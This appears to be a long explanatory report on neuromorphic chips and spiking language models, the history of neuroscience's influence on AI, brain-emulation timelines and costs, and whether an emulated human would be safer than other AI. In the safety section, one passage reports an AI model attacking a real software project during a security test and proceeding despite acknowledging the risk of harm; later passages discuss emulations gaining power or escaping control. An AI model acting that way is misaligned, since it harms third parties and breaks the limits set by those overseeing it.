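IBM's NorthPole chip (2023) keeps memory beside the arithmetic circuits but runs ordinary neural networks, without spikes, at low numerical precision. On a standard image-recognition network, it processed about 25 times as many pictures per joule as a GPU (the type of chip on which most AI runs) from the same manufacturing generation. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with three billion parameters on 16 NorthPole chips and reported about 73 times the energy efficiency of the fastest-responding GPU in its comparison. These results are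 good evidence for copying the brain's placement of memory, but they provide no evidence for using spikes. Each chip holds only 224 megabytes, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would need more than 2,000 chips for its parameters alone.

None of these machines has replaced the GPU. Sandia received Hala Point in early 2024 so its researchers could try brain-based computing at large scale, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*. Ericsson's researchers have tried Loihi 2 on telephone networks. Zador and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that neuromorphic chips still need to be manufactured at production scale. Even people who simulate brains have mostly moved to GPUs, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, and one GPU can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system.

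### When do spikes save energy?

A single spike can only express yes or no, so a spiking network usually runs for several time steps and expresses a larger number by spiking in more of them. Researchers commonly estimate its energy as

operations × share of neurons active per step × number of steps × 0.9 pJ,

where 0.9 pJ is the cost of one addition. They compare the result with an ordinary network at 4.6 pJ per multiply-and-add. Both figures describe 32-bit arithmetic on chips with 45-nanometre features, a manufacturing generation from about 2008. They cover only arithmetic, as *SpikeAD* (2026) points out. For a network that performs a billion operations, they give these results:

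| Network | Energy per operation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 4.6 pJ | 4.6 mJ |
| Spiking, 4 steps, 20% active | 4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72 pJ | 0.72 mJ |
| Spiking, 16 steps, 50% active | 16 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 7.2 pJ | 7.2 mJ |

A spiking network uses less energy than a comparable conventional one if the number of time steps multiplied by the share of active neurons is below about 5.1. In one stage of a network that detects objects in laser scans, 9% of the neurons were active over 13 steps. This gives a product of about 1.2 and a calculated energy saving of 4.3 times (*Neuromorphic LiDAR-based Bird's Eye View Object Detection using Energy-efficient Spiking Neural Networks* (2026)).

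However, few engineers trying to save energy would run a trained network in 32-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit multiply-and-add takes about 0.23 pJ, so an ordinary 8-bit network would use 0.23 mJ, a third of the better spiking result above. With 8-bit additions, at about 0.03 pJ each, the spiking network would use 0.024 mJ. A fair comparison has to give both networks the same optimizations and include the energy used to move data.

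Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried to compare the energy use of spiking and ordinary neural networks at similar precision in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*. Over five time steps, a spiking neuron can spike zero to five times, so it can express only six values. They therefore compared it with an ordinary neuron with a three-bit output, which can express eight. They also counted the energy needed to fetch connection strengths and send signals. The ordinary network fetches each strength once per input, while the spiking network fetches it again every time the input neuron spikes. Sending many tiny messages also uses more energy per bit than sending a few large ones, because each message needs its own address.

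Yan and colleagues found that, on typical neuromorphic hardware, a five-step spiking network saves energy only if fewer than 5.7% of its neurons are active per step on average. Under the simpler formula, a five-step network would use less energy than a 32-bit one at any level of activity, because 5 × 0.9 is less than 4.6.

*STEP* gives a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models:

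| Version of the same transformer | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 41.77 mJ | 1.39 mJ | 43.16 mJ |
| Ordinary, low precision | 16.34 mJ | 0.17 mJ | 16.51 mJ |
| Spiking | 11.57 mJ | 5.59 mJ | 17.16 mJ |

The spiking version does less arithmetic, but it has to store a precise voltage for every neuron from one step to the next, which cancels the saving. This comparison is also a calculation, and a different chip design would change the result.

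Spiking networks are poorly suited to still images because they have to process the same picture repeatedly. *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) estimated that an ordinary convolution, a common image-processing operation, takes 1.84 times as much energy as one step of its spiking equivalent, so the spiking version uses more energy if it needs two or more steps. Spikes make more sense when the input consists of occasional events. Some cameras, for example, report only the points where brightness changes. When such a camera faces an empty corridor, it sends almost no data, and a spiking network processing its output does almost no computation.

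### Spiking language models

Language models are a hard test for spiking networks because they are large and process a dense stream of data. The best-known attempt, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which converted Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model with seven billion parameters, into two new models. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) did the same with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The table gives the models' scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing would score 25%.

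| Converted model | Parameters | MMLU | MMLU of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B (September 2025) | 7 billion | 65.8% | 74.2% |
| SpikingBrain-76B (September 2025) | 76 billion, 12 billion active at a time | 73.6% | 75.3% |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B (April 2026) | 5 billion | 69.0% | 72.5% |

All three scored below the models they came from, including the one with ten times as many parameters. The gap is larger on harder tests. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the best version of SpikingBrain2.0 got 43% of the problems right, against 73% for the version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason.

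These scores come from the models before the researchers converted their internal signals into spikes. In the 2025 models, that conversion and the use of 8-bit connection strengths lowered scores by another one to two percentage points on average. On ordinary GPUs, SpikingBrain-7B starts answering a million-token input 26.5 times sooner than Qwen2.5-7B. This large speed gain comes from no longer comparing every word with every earlier word, rather than from spikes. Other developers use similar shortcuts without reference to brains.

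The conversion took only about 150 billion tokens (pieces of words) of further training, while training a model from scratch typically takes around 10 trillion. But the new models inherited most of their knowledge from an ordinary transformer that had already been trained at full cost, so the comparison doesn't show that brain-inspired design made a language model 50 times cheaper to build.

To make the neurons trainable at this scale, the researchers also removed the leak in each neuron's voltage, which eliminated one reason that the timing of inputs matters. The neurons keep only one feature of biological neurons, the use of spikes, and they use a few spikes to represent whole numbers.

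Pan, Feng and colleagues calculated that each operation would need an average of 1.13 spikes and so take 0.034 pJ, about a seventh of the energy of 8-bit arithmetic. They describe their assumptions about the chip as idealised. For SpikingBrain2.0, the group designed a circuit and simulated it in detail. The simulated circuit drew 317 milliwatts, against 593 for an 8-bit circuit at the same clock speed, which is a useful reduction but far from sevenfold. The circuit takes its data from outside, so a large memory would use additional energy.

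Other spiking language models from 2026 also lose a little accuracy and are estimated to save a lot of energy. *QuantaSpike* (2026) reports versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B that score 1.5 and 2.2 points below the originals. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports an estimated sixfold energy saving over 4-bit versions of models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Small gaps in accuracy can mislead when both models do badly. In *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026), a spiking model with a billion parameters used an estimated 17% of the energy of an ordinary model and scored 43.6% on common-sense tests, against the ordinary model's 44.3%. The tests offer two or four options per question, and guessing would average about 42%.

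In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters for a neuromorphic chip. Its connection strengths take only three values, so the chip can add and subtract where it would otherwise multiply. The model's neurons send 16-bit numbers rather than plain spikes. The researchers ran one block of the model on a chip and estimated the performance of the whole.

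The table compares it with two ordinary models of similar size on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for robots and other devices, and with the same 370-million-parameter model on the H100, a data-centre GPU.

| Hardware | Energy per token written | Energy per token read |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (estimated) | 405 mJ | 3.7 mJ |
| Jetson, ordinary models | 719 to about 1,200 mJ | 4.4 to 17.9 mJ |
| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | About 10,000 mJ | 0.9 to 6.1 mJ |

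Loihi 2 also generated text nearly three times as fast as the Jetson. Part of the gain may come from Loihi 2's lower precision, since the Jetson ran its models entirely in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 did poorly at generating text because it served one user at a time, which leaves most of the chip idle. Data centres normally process many requests together. On long inputs, which keep it busy, the H100 used about a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2.

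The model is weak, averaging 39.8% on six tests where guessing would score about 33%. Qwen2.5-500M, one of the ordinary models on the Jetson, averaged 51.1%. For now, the result is a reason to try such chips in small battery-powered devices, but not evidence that they would make a leading model cheaper to run.

### What has neuroscience given AI?

Neuroscience has influenced AI more through ideas than through chips. Artificial neural networks began as a model of nerve cells, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described as logical switches in 1943. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a learning machine from similar units. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered the simple and complex cells that VOneNet later imitated, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with layers of both kinds. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read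 handwritten digits, and convolutional networks like it dominated computer vision in the 2010s.

Reinforcement learning has more mixed origins. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed its central method in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' studies of animal learning. The method teaches a system to predict rewards and learn from its prediction errors. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal similar errors, so the algorithm helped explain the brain.

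Experience replay, in which a system stores past events and learns from them again later, has a similar history. Long-Ji Lin introduced it in 1992 so that programs could learn from less experience. Rats' brains also replay recent journeys during sleep, but Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton didn't publish their evidence of this until 1994. DeepMind's researchers later called the technique biologically inspired when they used it in their Atari-playing program.

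Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention, the mechanism at the centre of transformers, in 2014 so that a translation program could find the relevant words in a long sentence. Their reasoning did not depend on the brain, so Zador and colleagues overstate neuroscience's influence when they count attention among its contributions to AI.

Backpropagation, the learning rule behind all the leading models, draws little on neuroscience. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts them all accordingly. Nobody has found a brain doing this in the same form. Biological learning rules based on the timing of spikes use only information available at the synapse, so they suit chips that learn as they run. They have not matched backpropagation on large tasks, and backpropagation trained every language model in this section.

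The main advances in AI since 2020 came from training transformers on more data with more computing power, then improving them with reinforcement learning, first on people's ratings and later on answers that a computer can check. Of these methods, reinforcement learning has the clearest link to the study of animals, but AI researchers borrowed the idea decades earlier. Many large models also contain specialised groups of units and use only a few groups at a time. Pan and colleagues compare this with the specialised regions of the brain, though engineers adopted it to save computation.

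Zador and colleagues also cite recent work that links dopamine, the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus to particular reinforcement-learning methods. In all three cases, researchers used an idea from AI to explain the brain. The vision networks trained to match brain recordings are a better example of neuroscience helping AI, but they are small and no leading system depends on them.

### Could it give more?

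Zador and colleagues argue that AI has explored only a narrow range of designs and will need new ideas from neuroscience. Their article grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about 70 researchers and officials. They write that current systems perform poorly in the physical world, mostly stop learning after training, and use too much energy and data.

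The hippocampus stores an event after one or a few experiences, while the cortex learns slowly from many. Replay during sleep passes memories from the hippocampus to the cortex, so new learning doesn't wipe out old knowledge. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and a design with separate fast and slow memories might prevent this.

Their example for robots is a reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. It takes about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to be involved. When someone gets new glasses, the cerebellum corrects the reflex over hours or days, and the correction then moves into the fast circuit. A robot could similarly combine simple, dependable reflexes with slower learning that adjusts them.

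| Period | Some of the roadmap's goals |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | Several kinds of memory as add-on modules for existing AI; wearable devices that run spiking networks |
| 5–10 years | Stacked chips that combine sensors, memory and computation; networks that start from designed structure, as a newborn's brain does, instead of random values |
| 10–20 years | A computer that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt; robots that keep learning in people's homes |

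Zador and colleagues argue from history that perceptrons, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning were new ideas, not larger versions of old ones. If current methods stall, they argue, whoever has alternatives ready will move faster. They say this holds whether the stall comes in three years or in fifteen.

A sceptic can accept most of the history and still doubt the forecast, because the ideas that AI took from the brain were simple and general, and most are more than 40 years old. Neuroscience has since produced a lot of detail, but little of it has led to algorithms that beat the engineers' own. Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods exploiting growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with human insight built in. His argument also applies to insight about brains.

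Engineers are also working on the same three weaknesses without waiting for neuroscience. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that robots can now walk on natural terrain and that trained controllers race drones at champion level. They describe long inputs, document retrieval and further training as workarounds for the lack of real memory. If a workaround is good and cheap enough, it would remove most of the commercial reason to replace it. The same applies to chips, since designers of conventional chips can also lower precision, skip zeros and add memory next to the arithmetic, as NorthPole did.

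The two sides disagree mainly about whether today's methods will stall, and evidence about brains cannot settle that. The near-term goals are easier to judge. The case for NeuroAI would be much stronger if adding a fast memory modelled on the hippocampus let a language model learn a new job over several months without losing old skills, and did so better than retrieval at the same cost. Such a memory would also make the system harder to check, because its behaviour could change after the tests.

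## Could a human brain emulation arrive before other human-level AI?

A human brain emulation will probably not arrive before other human-level AI. An optimistic estimate from the leader of the field's main survey puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, and most recent forecasts put AGI earlier. If AGI came first, it would speed up brain research, but researchers would probably still need about a year to grow cells, scan tissue and test the result. Emulation could arrive first if progress in other AI stalled for a long time, or if governments halted other AI work while brain research continued.

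### Why emulation might come first

The argument for emulation is that it needs engineering, whereas de novo AI might need a discovery. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, lists four conditions for emulating a human brain:

- enough computing power to run the model in the necessary detail
- a project with the money to buy that computing power
- a technology that can scan at least one human brain in that detail
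- enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model

The conditions for emulating a brain do not include a theory of intelligence, and researchers can measure how close they are to meeting most of them. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out this advantage of having a known target in 2008.

Much of the difficulty of emulation is hidden in the neuroscience condition, because nobody knows the rules by which a brain's synapses change as it learns. AI built from scratch has also turned out not to need a theory of intelligence, because networks trained at large scale gained abilities that nobody designed. Emulation has therefore lost much of the advantage it seemed to have.

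### Forecasts for small brains, mice and people

Sandberg turned the four conditions into a simulation and ran it 100,000 times with randomly chosen values. In each run, serious work on scanning started within the following 30 years and took about ten years on average, while the time needed for the neuroscience was much less certain. Emulation arrived when the last condition was met. Among the runs in which it arrived, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4% fell before 2040.

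The median date in Sandberg's model depends heavily on how computing improves. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the runs. Using older data on computing costs moved the median to 2059. Assuming steady exponential growth instead of a curve that eventually levels off moved it to 2115, because the steady curve rose more slowly in the early decades. Sandberg describes the model's inputs as "the author's own guesses".

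Computing power now looks less likely to be the last obstacle, since AI companies own far more of it than a first emulation would need. That leaves scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg chose the timing of both by judgement, so his 2064 estimate is weak evidence. He also warned that if neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years in which the field seemed stuck, which is a reason not to rule out an unexpectedly early emulation. Computers able to run many copies would already exist by then.

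More recent forecasts start with small animals. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish in three to eight years, or between 2029 and 2034. Schons gives the same range and thinks the project would need about $100 million. If it succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

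Schons calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. The human estimate therefore runs from the late 2040s to nearly 2100. It assumes a generic human brain based on data from many individuals, and copying a particular person would take longer.

Eon Systems has a much earlier target for emulating a mouse brain, March 2028, according to The Decoder. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* called the timeline ambitious, "to put it mildly". The US National Institutes of Health is funding a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and researchers quoted by the McGovern Institute expect a complete map to take another 10 to 15 years. To meet its target, Eon would therefore probably have to guess most of the mouse's wiring.

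### The cost of mapping a mouse

A complete mouse connectome could take 17 years, according to Schons's summary of a 2023 estimate by the research charity Wellcome. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years, which works out to roughly $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year.

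Schons now thinks the map could take about five years and cost $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and the PATHFINDER tracing software. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, similarly predicted five years and a cost at least 100 times lower. Payne works for E11 Bio, which is developing the barcodes, so the prediction is also a statement of the organisation's goals.

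The $100 million figure looks low. PATHFINDER would probably still leave 3,600 person-years of proofreading, which would cost about $250–760 million at Wellcome's implied cost per person-year. Barcodes would have to remove most of that work, and nobody has used them on anything near a whole brain. Payne's plan requires roughly ten times as many distinguishable barcodes and ten times as much tissue every year. Schons's essay also gives a higher estimate for the first mouse map, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which already assumes that software does nearly all the proofreading.

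### The cost of scanning a person

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), the LessWrong essay, gives these estimates for imaging one:

| Method | Microscope-years | Rough cost today |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy, as LICONN's inventors did it | 900,000 | Not given |
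| Expansion microscopy with faster microscopes | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The cheapest version would take 16,000 microscope-years, so 16,000 microscopes could finish it in a year. It combines LICONN's tissue preparation with a microscope that works 56 times faster but can't yet resolve enough detail to trace every connection, and nobody has made the combination work. Staining for about 20 proteins would also take four or five rounds of imaging, which would multiply the time and cost accordingly.

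The electron microscopy figure is based on a calculation that 20 machines could image a mouse brain in four years. The essay describes this as something that has happened, but nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) used the speeds of three real systems to estimate that imaging a human brain would take between 333,333 and 3.6 million microscope-years. With the fastest of the three, which costs about $500,000 per microscope, finishing in ten years would take about 33,000 microscopes and roughly $17 billion before staff and maintenance.

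Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the LessWrong essay's appendices, which contain the essay's detailed estimates, and they need checking. One appendix gives the width of a one-millimetre block of tissue after sixteenfold expansion as 16 centimetres. The correct figure is 16 millimetres, so the appendix overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold. The mistake does not affect the estimate of microscope time.

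The images also take up a lot of space. Google Research estimates that mapping a human brain could require up to a zettabyte of data, or a billion terabytes. Collins and colleagues assumed coarser images and estimated about a fifth of that, which would take about $2.3 billion worth of hard disks to store at 2023 prices. A real project would probably compress the data as it arrived.

Tracing the neurons could cost more than imaging them. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the total cost of mapping will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which is still about $86 billion for a human brain. Schons extrapolates from present costs that the first human map would cost about $100 billion. The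 estimate of tens of billions for a complete human emulation therefore depends on mapping getting much cheaper.

### Running the model

The main computing estimate in the LessWrong essay starts from a fairly detailed model in which each neuron has five compartments. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the program updates each one 10,000 times a second, using about eight arithmetic operations each time:

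170 × 10¹² × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The neurons add only about 2%. An H100, the GPU the essay uses as its unit, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this kind per second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 H100s. Fetching the data for every synapse at every step would raise the number to between 400,000 and a million.

Almost all of that work is wasted, because a neuron in the cortex fires about one to five times a second. A program can update a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and calculate in one go how much the synapse has changed since the last spike. The essay estimates that this would cut the computation for the whole simulation by a factor of 10 to 50. Lower-precision arithmetic halves the remaining work, while adding long-term plasticity roughly doubles it. The result is between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, which a few thousand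 GPUs could handle.

Memory then becomes the limit. The GPUs have to hold the current state of every synapse, whether or not it is active, and that takes about 3.5 million gigabytes. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

3,500,000 ÷ 80 ≈ 44,000 GPUs

The essay's range is 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs. Its lower and middle figures assume that engineers can delete the weakest half or more of the synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. At a rental price of $2 an hour per GPU, the middle figure of 20,000 GPUs would cost $40,000 an hour, and the full range would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

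The emulation would run at one to five times human speed. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds, and all the GPUs must finish one step before any can start the next. They therefore have 100 microseconds to compute each step at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times. Calculating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds per step, so this number of GPUs can't reach ten times human speed. Even five times is far below the 1,000 times or more that Hanson expected for emulated people, though future hardware could be faster.

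Even real-time speed may be optimistic. Fudan University's simpler human-scale model, running on 14,000 GPUs, was about 120 times slower than a living brain. Schons attributes this mainly to GPUs waiting for messages from one another. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive does not remove those messages.

On present hardware, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that the essay's author assumes for a senior professional. An emulation built in the 2040s would run on cheaper hardware. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a 200-fold gap would close in about 19 years. But other AI would become cheaper to run too. The same 20,000 GPUs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model if each copy used 8 to 16 of them.

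### Forecasts for other AI

Forecasts for de novo AI have moved earlier, whichever method is used. Sarma and colleagues reported early in 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, expected it within one to four years. The median date in the large survey of AI researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than the survey's median a year before. The LessWrong essay forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

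These forecasts deserve caution too. The field lacks forecasts whose target dates have passed, so nobody can check how accurate its methods are. A survey's wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, and people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Sarma and colleagues therefore also advise planners to rethink long timelines if AI can finish software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

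| Milestone | Forecast | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a fly or young zebrafish | 2029–2034 | Schons |
| Emulation of a mouse | By March 2028 | Eon Systems |
| Emulation of a mouse | 2030s, perhaps ten years later | Schons |
| Emulation of a generic human brain | Late 2040s, perhaps 20–50 years later | Schons |
| Emulation of a human brain | 2064 (median) | Sandberg |
| AGI | By 2030 | Some leaders of AI companies |
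| AGI | Probably 2031–2036 | The LessWrong essay's author |
| AGI | 2030s | Prediction markets and computing-based models |
| Machines outperforming people at every task | 2047 (median) | Survey of AI researchers |

The forecast dates for emulation and AGI are close only if one compares Schons's optimistic date with the survey's median. This comparison is unfair because Schons's date could easily slip by decades, while the survey is from 2023 and other methods now give earlier dates for AGI.

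The dates also depend on each other. AI already traces neurons, and if human emulation arrives much earlier than Schons expects, better AI will probably be the main reason. An early emulation is therefore most likely in a future where very capable AI already exists.

### How much AI would speed up the brain work

AI helps most with computer work, such as tracing neurons and fitting models. Schons doubts that these gains will multiply through a process with dozens of steps, each depending on the last, because many of the steps involve handling tissue. For example, suppose a project would take 20 years, with 15 for analysis and five for growing cells, preparing tissue and imaging it. Even if an AI did all the analysis instantly, the project would still take five years.

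More money could shorten some of the physical work. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and the LessWrong essay estimates spending at probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year. AI receives hundreds of billions. Adding microscopes would cut imaging time almost in proportion to their number. But chemically preparing the tissue takes several weeks no matter how many laboratories share the work, and neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature.

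The author of the LessWrong essay estimates how long the remaining work would take if AGI arrived tomorrow:

| Step | Time | Why it can't be rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs time to mature |
| Test the whole method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Scanning destroys the brain, so a mistake with a person would be irreversible |
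| Scan a human brain and build the model | 2–4 months | Tissue preparation and imaging are physical work |

Each step depends on the one before, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The author suggests about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but thinks more than a year is more realistic. Careful researchers might also want to test the method on monkeys.

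The first step is the least certain because it includes learning the rules of plasticity. The author estimates that this would cost about $100 million if a million measurements are enough, and $5–10 billion if it takes 100 million. AI might replace most of the measurements with molecular simulations. These now cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as experiments, but better algorithms could make them much cheaper. Researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

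Checking the finished emulation could take longer than any of these steps. Errors in the plasticity rules might take months or years of experience to show up. Even at five times human speed, testing whether an emulation stays stable over a decade of experience would take two years.

A superintelligent AI might find a way to avoid some of this work. The LessWrong essay argues that it probably could not find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, because the wiring of one person's brain contains about two million gigabytes of information spread through 1.2 litres of tissue. No known method could read all of that from a living brain without damaging it. The essay acknowledges that it is not based on a thorough search for alternatives. The argument is also weaker for a generic human emulation, which could take much of its wiring from statistics, genes and partial scans of many people. An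 AI that could fill in those gaps well enough might avoid imaging a whole human brain, but it would still have to test the result against living tissue.

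## Would an emulated human be safer than an AI built from scratch?

An accurate emulation of a kind and sensible person would start with human motives, which engineers have to train into other AI with mixed success. This advantage depends on reproducing the person's character, and errors may spoil character more easily than intelligence. An emulation would also live in conditions no human has faced, and testing it thoroughly could mean treating a person cruelly. Researchers have tools for looking inside language models but no comparable tools for a detailed model of a human brain.

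### The case for copying a person

An AI built from scratch has only the goals its makers manage to give it. In 2017 Eth thought it would be extremely hard to spell out values such as fairness or happiness for a machine. Nobody would have to explain them to an emulation. If the original person felt compassion, an accurate copy would feel it too, or at least act as if it did.

Language models have since removed part of this difficulty, because they learn what people mean by fairness from human writing. Critics of emulation conclude that nobody needs to copy a brain to study human values, especially since researchers can also interview living people. But a model can describe a value without acting on it. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test in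 July 2026, and that in later replays it often acknowledged the risk of harm and went ahead anyway. People also do things they know are wrong, but guilt and fear of disgrace hold most of them back, and an accurate emulation would have those feelings or their equivalent.

People also have long experience judging one another. Eth points out that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies. Eth expects the people choosing whom to copy first would prefer someone more ethical than themselves, because the stakes would be high.

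A trusted person could then do safety work on a large scale. This is a central hope of advocates of "digital people", the writer Holden Karnofsky's term for minds that run as software. Copies could review an AI system's decisions when there are too few human reviewers, and they would narrow the gap in power between people and machines. Eth adds that they could supply far more of the human judgements from which an AI learns values. These benefits depend on emulations running quickly and cheaply, which the first ones probably would not.

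Eth also expects a bad emulation to do less damage than a bad AI. Billions of human-level minds already exist, and none has taken over the world. An AI built from scratch might be far more capable than any person when it first appears. So far, though, such AI has improved in steps over several years, and researchers have been able to study each model before the next arrived.

### Would the copy have the same character?

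The brain's tolerance of small mistakes, which Eth relies on, probably protects abilities better than character. In one form of frontotemporal dementia, people lose empathy and self-restraint while their memory and speech still work fairly well. An emulation with a similar fault might pass an intelligence test and still be dangerous.

Drugs can change what a person wants. Dopamine agonists, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease, imitate dopamine in the brain. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied about 3,000 patients in 2010 and found that 17% of those taking these drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of those not taking them. A modeller who set dopamine signals slightly too high in an emulated brain might cause the same kind of change without knowing it.

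Critics also say that a common variant of the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, affects how people think. This example is weaker because later studies found that the variant had little or no effect.

The drug evidence is also somewhat reassuring. More than four in five patients on dopamine agonists had none of these problems, and most people who take antidepressants or sleep badly remain recognisably themselves. An imperfect emulation might therefore resemble the original person on a bad day. But if an emulation started gambling, a modeller could not simply reduce a dose, as a doctor can, and would have to work out which of trillions of numbers was wrong. Errors could also push a model into states that no living brain can reach, where experience with patients would not help predict its behaviour.

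Eth draws the relation between safety and resemblance to the brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first as resemblance increases, because an AI that shares some of the brain's design is harder to align than a cleanly engineered one. It rises again only when the copy is close enough to inherit human values. If the curve is right, a poor emulation would be less safe than a cleanly engineered AI, because it would have the brain's complexity but might not have human values.

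Researchers could test for this by examining the volunteer thoroughly before the scan and giving the emulation the same interviews and tasks afterwards. They could not test the two side by side, because the scan destroys the brain. Even a perfect copy might behave differently after waking up without a body and knowing that the original had died, so testers would struggle to tell whether a change came from grief or a modelling error. A generic emulation built from many people's scans would be even harder to check, because there would be no original to compare it with.

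### Power, speed and copying

Even a perfect emulation of a person could become untrustworthy. Many rulers who took office promising to limit their own power later extended it. Their record somewhat overstates the danger, because people who want power are more likely to get it, and a project could choose a volunteer who had never sought any. It may also understate the danger, because even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order, while someone who could copy themselves would need fewer other people. Eth's point that no human-level mind has taken over the world is based on people who could not copy themselves. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that uploading could cause humanity to lose control of the world or even go extinct.

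Running at high speed would also strain an emulation. Hanson expected typical emulations to run 1,000 times as fast as a living person. At that speed, a living colleague who took a minute to answer a question would seem to take almost 17 hours, and a normal working day would feel like nearly a year. Such an emulation would have little company except other emulations, and nobody knows what that would do to a human mind over several decades of experience. The first emulations would probably run at close to human speed and mostly avoid this problem.

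Copying one trusted person also removes the protection of having different people. Suppose that 5% of carefully screened people would abuse a powerful position. Among 100 different people, about five would do so, and the other 95 could stop them. If a project instead made 100 copies of one screened person, there would be a 95% chance that none of the copies would abuse the position and a 5% chance that all of them would. The copies would diverge as they had different experiences, but they would share the temptations they started with.

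Emulations of different people would therefore be safer than many copies of one person. Eth suggests drawing emulations from diverse cultures and connects this to AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. A well-coordinated group of emulations might come close to this, but they might also quarrel as people do. Each additional person would need a separate scan.

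### Making an emulation smarter

Some people hope to start with a faithful emulation and improve it step by step, without changing its values, until it is far more capable than any human. The emulation would probably try to avoid modifications that alter its values, but it could avoid only those whose effects it foresaw.

The risks of many small changes to an emulated brain add up. If each change had a 99% chance of leaving the person's values intact, and the chances were independent, 100 changes would leave them intact only about 37% of the time. Engineers could reduce this risk by saving a copy before each change and restoring it if the new version behaved badly. They would need to compare each version with the original as well as the previous one, or a series of tiny shifts could pass every test and still add up to a different person.

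An unmodified copy of a person might judge a slightly cleverer version of itself well, but it could not follow the reasoning of a much cleverer one. People also change their minds for good reasons as they learn more. If the improved version stopped caring about something the original cherished, the original might not be able to tell whether the improved version had become wiser or lost a value. Critics argue that greatly increasing intelligence would disturb a brain far more than a drug does, and that engineers would understand the effects better in an AI whose design they controlled.

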